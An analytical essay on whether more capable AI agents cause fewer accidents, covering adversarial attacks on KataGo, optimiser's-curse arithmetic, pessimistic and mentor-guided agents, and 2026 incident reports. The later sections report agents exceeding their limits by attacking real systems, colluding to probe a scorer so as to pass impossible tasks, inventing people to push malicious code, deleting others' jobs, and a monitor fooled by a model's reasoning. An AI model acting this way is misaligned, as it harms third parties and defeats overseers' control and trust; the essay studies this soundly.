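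These experiments are only indirect evidence about accidents. When a language model writes an overlong answer, the error is in the reward model's estimate of what people like, not in a prediction of physical effects. But an agent that searches for the plan with the best predicted results similarly tends to favour plans whose results its world model overestimates.

### Superhuman play and beginners' mistakes

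KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The opponent otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it.

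For most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

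More search helped only modestly. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of games. The search relies on a network that misjudges ring-shaped groups, so it can examine many positions and still misjudge the important ones.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs by training new opponents against each repaired program:

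| Program | Positions searched per move | Games lost to the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-built ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer began the first repair in December 2022 by adding ring positions to its training. In one test in May 2023, the original opponent lost all 50 of its games, but after further training it won 47% against a KataGo that searched much more. Tseng and colleagues also found another weakness in the version from the end of 2023. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

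After the second repair, KataGo could beat nearly every opponent it had trained against, but it was still vulnerable to new ones. One that was trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the repair did make KataGo harder to exploit. The third repair also failed, which suggests that the network type is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays itself may never meet positions that neither side would choose. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

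The positions that expose KataGo's weakness hardly ever arise in ordinary games, so nobody would guess from its average record that it had one. KataGo still fails Arbital's test of efficiency, because an amateur can point out the mistake. An agent in the world doesn't usually face an opponent trained to find its blind spots, but its own planning can find them, because a search for plans the model rates highly will also find plans the model overrates. Preventing accidents through superhuman prediction therefore requires more than predictions that are superhuman on average.

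### More options, more problems

Arbital's *Context disaster* applies similar reasoning to testing. In its simplest example, programmers build an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it learns that tickling works, the programmers rule that out. Later it discovers that giving people heroin works, and eventually it could fill the galaxies with molecular smiley faces. Its goal stays the same throughout, but the best way to achieve it changes with each new set of options.

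In symbols, let U be what the AI maximises and V be what people value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI at all. The change is then

V(best plan by U among a few options) > 0, but V(best plan by U among many) < 0

The entry calls this "more options, more problems". It also describes two other ways that an AI's good early behaviour can mislead. The AI may hide its aims until nobody can stop it, or heavy optimisation may push part of it into a strange state that never arose in testing.

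Yudkowsky's argument is about goals, and the AI he describes may foresee the harm it causes. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent rewarded for reducing power cuts loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it may foresee the harm too. But Yudkowsky's argument also holds if U is the value an agent predicts and V is the value that results.

Suppose the wheat system knows 100 familiar methods, each worth 10, and estimates their values with a typical error of 1. Its highest estimate will be about 12.5. It can also invent new methods, which are all slightly harmful, worth −2 each, but it estimates their values with a typical error of 5. If it invents 10, its highest estimate for a new method will be about 5.7, so it chooses a familiar one. If it invents 1,000, its highest estimate for a new method will be about 14.2, so it chooses a harmful one. People who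 observed the system only while it could invent 10 methods would have seen nothing wrong.

Arbital also warns that a patch may block one form of bad behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. The repairs to KataGo fit this description well. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, different enough to beat KataGo but not much harder for a human to handle.

### When better models outpace stronger search

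If errors follow a bell curve, improving the agent's model easily makes up for a wider search. Going from 1,000 options to a million raises the overestimate by half, so an agent can offset the thousandfold increase by cutting its errors by a third. In the last example, the system can invent about 300 new methods before it chooses a harmful one if its typical error on them is 5, and over 800,000 if that error is 3. This is good evidence for the negligible-accident view wherever the agent's mistakes are like measurement noise.

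The result is very different if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x². Searching a thousand times as many options then makes the largest error about 32 times as big, so the agent has to shrink all its errors by the same factor to keep the largest from growing. Hidden faults and KataGo's ring-shaped groups are closer to this case, since the model is nearly always right and occasionally very wrong. Improving the average estimate helps little here unless it also removes the rare large errors.

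An agent can use its search to look for actions whose value it has overestimated. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so fixing a flaw takes fairly little computing once someone has found it. Reward models benefit similarly from fresh feedback. If developers split the same training into k rounds and collect new human judgements for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold score rises by βd × ln k, assuming α and β stay the same.

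Both methods need a way to find out when the model was wrong. A Go program can check its model by playing the game to the end, and a developer can ask people which answer they prefer. To check what its model predicts for a river, the wheat system would have to release a bacterium into one.

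## Whether a capable agent would keep to what it can predict

The wheat system could also have recommended a forty-first field instead of a river basin. It had records of every trial, so it could tell that nobody had tried the bacterium outside greenhouses and wheat fields. An agent that always chose the tested setting would keep q, the share of its actions outside the tested regime, close to zero, and would seldom cause an accident even if its predictions were ordinary. So the negligible-accident view doesn't require an agent to predict everything, as long as it knows roughly what it can predict and has good reason to stay within that.

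### What a patient agent has to lose

A catastrophe that destroys an agent, or the things it cares about, also ends everything it could have achieved later. How much this matters to the agent depends on how much it values the future. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of value a year for as long as it survives, and counts each year as worth γ times the year before. All the years after this one are then worth

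γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, that is 99 units. For an impatient agent with γ = 0.5, it is 1 unit.

Both agents can now take a gamble that adds 0.5 units this year but has a 2% chance of ending everything from next year on. The patient agent expects to lose 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 units, so it declines. The impatient agent expects to lose only 0.02 units, so it accepts. They agree about the odds, and the impatient agent may even be the better predictor.

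Even a patient agent may risk ending everything if the gain is permanent. Suppose another gamble raises the agent's output by 5% permanently, starting this year, but has a 2% chance of ending everything immediately. It multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.03, whatever γ is, so both agents prefer it to doing nothing. An agent that took such a gamble every year would have about a 36% chance of surviving 50 years and a 13% chance of surviving 100, although its expected output would keep growing.

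The patient agent does better still if it can learn about the danger first. Suppose a year of study would show for certain whether the gamble is safe. The agent could then take it if it is safe and refuse it otherwise, and would give up only one year of the extra 5%. The total value of each choice is:

| | Never gamble | Gamble now | Study for a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient agent (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 102.9 | 104.9 |
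| Impatient agent (γ = 0.5) | 2 | 2.058 | 2.049 |

The patient agent studies first, while the impatient one goes ahead. Waiting is only worthwhile if the study can reveal the danger, and a one-year study would not reveal a fault that takes ten years to develop.

A disaster from any of these gambles would not strictly be an accident, but an agent that accepts a known 2% risk for a small gain presumably won't hold back when it doesn't know the risk. It may also underestimate the risk, especially for the option it ranks highest.

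### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Competition can make even a patient agent hurry. Suppose a rival may take the gamble while the agent studies, capturing the whole benefit and leaving the agent with its usual 1 unit a year. If the chance of this is above about 40%, the patient agent does better to gamble now. If the rival's attempt could also cause the disaster, waiting is worth even less, because the agent's caution no longer protects it.

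Some agents have little stake in the future. An AI system whose task ends at the harvest has no reason of its own to care about the following year, and neither does one that scores each season separately. Other agents can earn rewards only by trying new things. A system that a company runs to discover new fertilisers gets nothing for recommending an existing one.

An agent also has a stake only in what its goal covers. The collapse of the fisheries destroyed no wheat, so a version of the wheat system whose goal covered only wheat would have had no reason to spend a year studying the river. It would not have found the danger, and the collapse would still have been an accident.

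Finally, an agent might not choose its own tasks. In juggins's example of the incompetence gap, people responded to a more reliable AI by giving it larger projects. A cautious agent could refuse them, but its users might then switch to an agent that accepts them.

### Safer cars, riskier driving

There is some evidence about how people respond to safer tools, most of it from driving. Drivers may go faster or leave less room between cars when their own car protects them better. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) trace this idea, the offset hypothesis, to Lave and Weber (1970), and credit the economist Sam Peltzman with first applying it rigorously, to the American car safety rules of the 1960s.

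Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, described his evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". He is better known for a stronger claim, which Robertson (1977) summarises in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*: more deaths among people outside the cars offset the safety rules' effect on deaths inside them. Robertson contrasts this with several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Both findings could be true if drivers kept most of the protection and other people bore the extra risk.

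Later tests disagree about the size of the effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices seemed to far outweigh it. Drivers' response looks stronger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, looked at NASCAR, the American stock-car series. After NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased.

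These results are fairly easy to reconcile. If a device halves the chance that an accident kills the driver, accidents have to double before the benefit disappears. If drivers have 20% more accidents, driver deaths still fall by 40%. But the device doesn't protect pedestrians, whose risk rises by 20%. Racing drivers also have rivals to beat, which may be why those in Formula One gave up so much of their added safety.

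On ordinary roads, then, people seem to offset only part of the safety gain, which mildly supports the negligible-accident view. But this may not hold for more capable agents. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly without making the car more powerful, whereas an AI system that predicts better can usually do more as well. Drivers also adjust to a risk they know from long experience, and none of these studies covers people deciding whether to try something nobody has done before.

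### The agent that has to try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined what happens without that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

They studied agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent must eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has got to:

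V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to time t, V* is the value of the best possible course of action from there, and V^π is the value of what the agent will do. Even an agent caught in an inescapable trap satisfies the guarantee, because no other agent could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent with this guarantee is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated. By "incapacitated" they mean that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to get itself destroyed, which for an advanced agent would be a severe loss of ability. (They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction.) The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward for ever. It then goes roughly like this:

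1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan 1,000 times and gives it up for good.
2. There is a possible world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which the 1,001st try brings the maximum reward for ever.
3. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can't give the plan up. It has to keep trying every plan, without end, in any situation that keeps recurring.
4. If one of those plans has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero.

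The theorem does not establish when the disaster would happen. A weaker guarantee, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall approach zero, leads to much the same result.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

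Even a very clever agent may lack this guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world and maximises its expected reward, doesn't have it and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI that chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent thinks the other action is equally likely to give nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or to give nothing forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the other action once at the start is worth 0.5875 a step on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates the chance that the action will ever give a reward at about one in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action and never finds out whether the other would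 have started giving rewards at step 101.

Like AIXI, the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review are idealised reasoners, and they consider the same range of possible worlds. One of these agents may test every plan until something destroys it, while AIXI may settle for what it knows. All of them can learn about the world extremely well, so the difference comes from the goals and exploration rules their designers gave them. This is fairly strong evidence that capability alone does not produce restraint, at least among idealised agents.

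### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built restraint into an agent. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of the world. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across that set. Suppose the wheat system gives a 1% probability to a model in which releasing the bacterium ruins everything. If β is 95%, it might leave that model out and release the bacterium. If β is 99.9%, it has to include the model, and it won't release the bacterium as long as it has any better option.

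The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes a given event of this kind by its own choice:

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gave the true model. Imagine a world identical to the real one, except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. The ratio c is the agent's initial probability for that world divided by its initial probability for the real one. The agent can't distinguish the two worlds until the event happens, so it can never rule out the bad one. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always plans for the bad world, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action, or lets a mentor choose if every action looks that bad. The mentor could be a person or another system that people already trust.

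The guarantee doesn't require the designers to describe the catastrophe, or even to recognise it when it happens, but β may have to be extremely high. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%, so the agent has to plan for worlds that make up the last ten-millionth of its belief. A β of 0.95 would guarantee nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the early decisions while the agent learns. If that raised w to 90%, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

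The theorem also requires the true model to be among those the agent considers. An agent that considers every computable world can more or less assume this, but nobody can build one, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only for very simple sets of models. The wheat system's model contained nothing about rivers, so a pessimistic version of it would have planned for the worst that could happen in a wheat field without considering rivers.

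In the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, though the proof doesn't establish how long this takes. It can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

But a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented good outcomes as thoroughly as bad ones. It sees no use in causing a plague or in curing a disease for the first time, because both would be unprecedented. It can improve on familiar work, but only the mentor can be the first to try something new, so the mentor has to bear the risk.

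### Asking for help

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of its steps.

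In Mentee's design, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving or vetoing the agent's choice. Cohen and colleagues prefer this for complex environments, because a person who may never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise one that an agent proposes. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but they don't claim that Mentee is safe overall. It could still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it generalised badly from what it had seen.

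Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much help an agent needs. In their model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps. It never sees the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the advice for situation x′ in situation x adds at most

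L × (distance between x and x′)

to the risk, for some constant L.

Their first result is that, even with this assumption, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain in the worst case to cause a catastrophe if T is large enough. This holds even when the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent can't ask about most of them and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds very little risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe almost inevitable.

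The outlook is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a learner could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal. Plaut and colleagues' agent keeps a list of patterns the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's answers. This makes its mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each one, it asks for help whenever its situation is too different from every case in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As T grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

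In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. An agent might face two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. On its own, it can't tell which is which, so no trial-and-error method can guarantee a good result. The paper's agent can ask a mentor for help. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are permanent, and the agent again asks less and less often.

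The price is the number of questions. If a situation has n independent features, the limit on the share of steps with a question falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the number of steps needed to bring that limit down to one in ten is:

| Features of a situation | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
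| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |

These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But a river has many more than ten features that matter, and an agent that has to ask at most steps doesn't save its users much work.

The agent must also notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Advice about a 3 mm spot normally applies to a 3.1 mm one, but if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a good description has to show that the two spots are very different. In the wheat system's data, the fields of the river basin may have looked like the forty test fields, with the same soil and rainfall. The important difference was the river, and an agent whose description of a field left it out would have seen no reason to ask.

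Greater capability could help, because a more capable agent should be better at noticing unfamiliar situations and might learn the mentor's pattern from fewer answers. However, all of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, and a mentor is most reliable on work that people already understand, whereas no ecologist has watched this bacterium live in a river. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses that have no such mentor. An ecologist could still be a safe mentor for the wheat system, but only by telling it to stay out of the river. The seed company would then have to accept a smaller harvest than a less cautious competitor might promise.

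## What AI agents have done as they became more capable

AI developers now release new models every few months and test each one for destructive behaviour. Comparing the results gives a rough check on whether agents' mistakes become rarer or just larger as they improve, which can't be determined from theorems about idealised agents.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, rates the model as the best-aligned the company had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every measure. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

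The company explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and her skill lets her take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. Her clients may therefore be in more danger than the novice's, even if a fall isn't certain. This happens when the danger of the routes increases faster than her skill.

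Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability raises the risk:

- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad goal or badly misunderstands a request.
- It often chooses methods that the average user finds less intuitive, which makes its work harder to check.
- It is usually reliable, so people give it more freedom and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely.

In the harm accounting, greater harm from each mistake raises D and wider use raises N. Weaker oversight probably raises D too, because people notice mistakes later. As the comparison predicts, Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they used it widely, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models.

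One of the resulting incidents resembles the wheat case on a smaller scale. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, which was running on a server and no longer producing useful results. The model also took down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic calls this reckless, meaning that the model appears to ignore safety constraints that are explicit or common sense. It uses the word loosely, generally without implying anything about how the model reasoned or assessed the risk. So the word doesn't show whether the model failed to predict that everyone else's jobs would stop, or predicted it and went ahead.

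### Rarer mistakes with larger effects

Anthropic tested for this kind of behaviour by having models take over half-finished tasks that were hard to complete without side effects, with little time and nobody to ask for guidance. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases, the lowest rate of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It gave up too easily or was otherwise ineffective in only another 0.5% of cases, so frequent giving up does not explain its low rate of destructive actions.

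In a second test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used.

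Both tests measure how often a model does something destructive, not how much damage follows. In the first test, another AI model simulated the computer, so nothing real could be damaged. On severity, Anthropic reports only that Mythos Preview's reckless actions tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, but that count can't establish whether total harm rose or fell without the number of sessions and a common measure of damage.

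Nearly all of these incidents, including all of the most severe, involved early versions of the model. Even those versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic then changed the training several times to reduce such behaviour. It did not see the final version misbehave as severely, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The early and final versions presumably had similar abilities, so much of the improvement probably came from the changes in training rather than better foresight.

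Anthropic had not expected the severe incidents. It spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before releasing it to staff, and the review went well. But its automated tests struggled to reproduce long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Staff used the model under conditions in which Anthropic had not tested its predictions about it. Anthropic later urged outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

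The improvement did not continue with every release. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on alignment, and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8. By November the company offered Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The safety results are in a separate system card, so these scores are evidence that the models can do more, but not that their mistakes have become rarer or more common.

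### Attacks during testing

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents such tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on impossible tasks. They recognised that the attack was outside their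 assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

The agents also misjudged the scorer, believing it would check how they had found their answers. They had already worked out the answers they needed to submit and, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. If they had understood the scorer better, they might not have attacked, but they would still have had the same disregard for the rules.

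METR's account has limits. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks, with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations:

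| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but warned that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

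These numbers are too small to rank the models with much confidence. Even 44 runs without an incident are consistent with a true incident rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some task instructions were faulty and led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, although this doesn't explain every case. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

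### Disregard and failed foresight

An agent disregards a harm if it goes ahead despite predicting the harm or knowing that the action is forbidden. Its foresight fails if it doesn't predict the harm. The two can look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies, because better prediction would not stop an agent that acts despite what it already knows.

One way to test whether an agent caused harm by mistake is to rerun it from a point before the harmful act, with better information. If it was simply mistaken, it should now stop. Anthropic tried this after finding four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access but had been connected through a set-up error. It has studied three of these incidents in depth, and they turned out quite differently.

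Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is the closest of the three to failed foresight, though the model almost never questioned its assumption.

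An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy. It stopped its attack immediately when it realised the internet was real. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Making it clearer that it was not in a simulation did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the evidence without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

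So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly, but didn't while pursuing its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which isn't clearly either disregard or failed foresight. It is a problem for the negligible-accident view because an agent may show excellent foresight on a neutral test but use it badly when an accurate prediction would get in the way of its task.

A model's own statements are poor evidence of which kind of failure occurred. In July Anthropic reported that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it should not have based such strong claims on what the models said. One type of monitor Anthropic was testing would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. AISI is also uncertain when the agents in its incident understood that they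 were acting on real people.

Other evidence does point to disregard. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 for its June system card and found signs that the model was aware, while acting recklessly or destructively, that such actions were transgressive. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on a separate AISI study of cheating, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

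When an agent knowingly does forbidden harm, it is not an accident, so someone who holds the negligible-accident view can fairly set many of these incidents aside. But the incidents weaken the assumption that an agent will avoid a harm it can foresee. As with the patient and impatient agents, an agent that knows the risk also needs a motive to hold back.

The organisations running the tests are a better example of failed foresight. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use that access against real people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". If AISI is treated as the agent and the models as its tools, this was an unforeseen consequence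 of the kind the relocation view predicts. AISI had based its expectations on weaker models, and using stronger ones took it beyond the conditions it had tested.

### Two models, opposite results

Several tests compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's more capable successor to it. In September AISI ran a simulation in which models could carry out supply chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software it relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. OpenAI has published its own comparison, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes. The two tests found opposite trends:

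| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unsanctioned attack in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5, an earlier model, completed no attacks in AISI's simulation. On AISI's figures alone, unsanctioned attacks become more common with each model.

Part of this increase could come from skill, because a model has to succeed to complete an attack. Suppose Astra finishes 90% of the attacks it starts and Sol finishes 20%. Both models would then have started an attack in about 32% of runs, and the difference in completed attacks would reflect ability, not willingness. Astra is more skilled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in a later test, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. No human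 defenders opposed them, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. But AISI observed more unsanctioned attack activity of various kinds from Astra in September, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

Astra was more careful than Sol in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed, local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside those limits.

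The two sets of results may both be right. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work, while AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's filters switched off. A model could easily have become safer in ordinary work and more dangerous in difficult work, which is roughly Anthropic's point about the guide. But OpenAI has a product to sell, and Socket complains that its launch announcement left out independent findings that its system card described. AISI warns that in its tests Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

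Anthropic's tests show a more encouraging change. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across Anthropic's released models, though Mythos 5 was something of an exception, and more alignment training reduced it further. Training again seems to matter a great deal, but comparing releases can't separate its effect from that of capability because both change from one model to the next.

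This evidence moderately supports the idea that each serious failure gets larger as agents become more capable, since weaker models could not have carried out some of these attacks. It doesn't support a simple rule that more capable agents are either safer or more reckless. None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, so there is little evidence about catastrophes, where the two views differ most.

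### Counting accidents properly

The rate of incidents depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests where it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident, which involved one run, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because it includes a huge number of sessions that gave the model little opportunity to attack anything.

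To compare generations fairly, developers would need to report how often each model had an opportunity to do serious harm and how often it did so. They would also need to run old and new models on the same tasks, with the same instructions, permissions, safeguards and computing limit. The computing limit matters because AISI has found that raising it changes an agent's measured capability. Results with and without safeguards would both be useful, since they measure different things.

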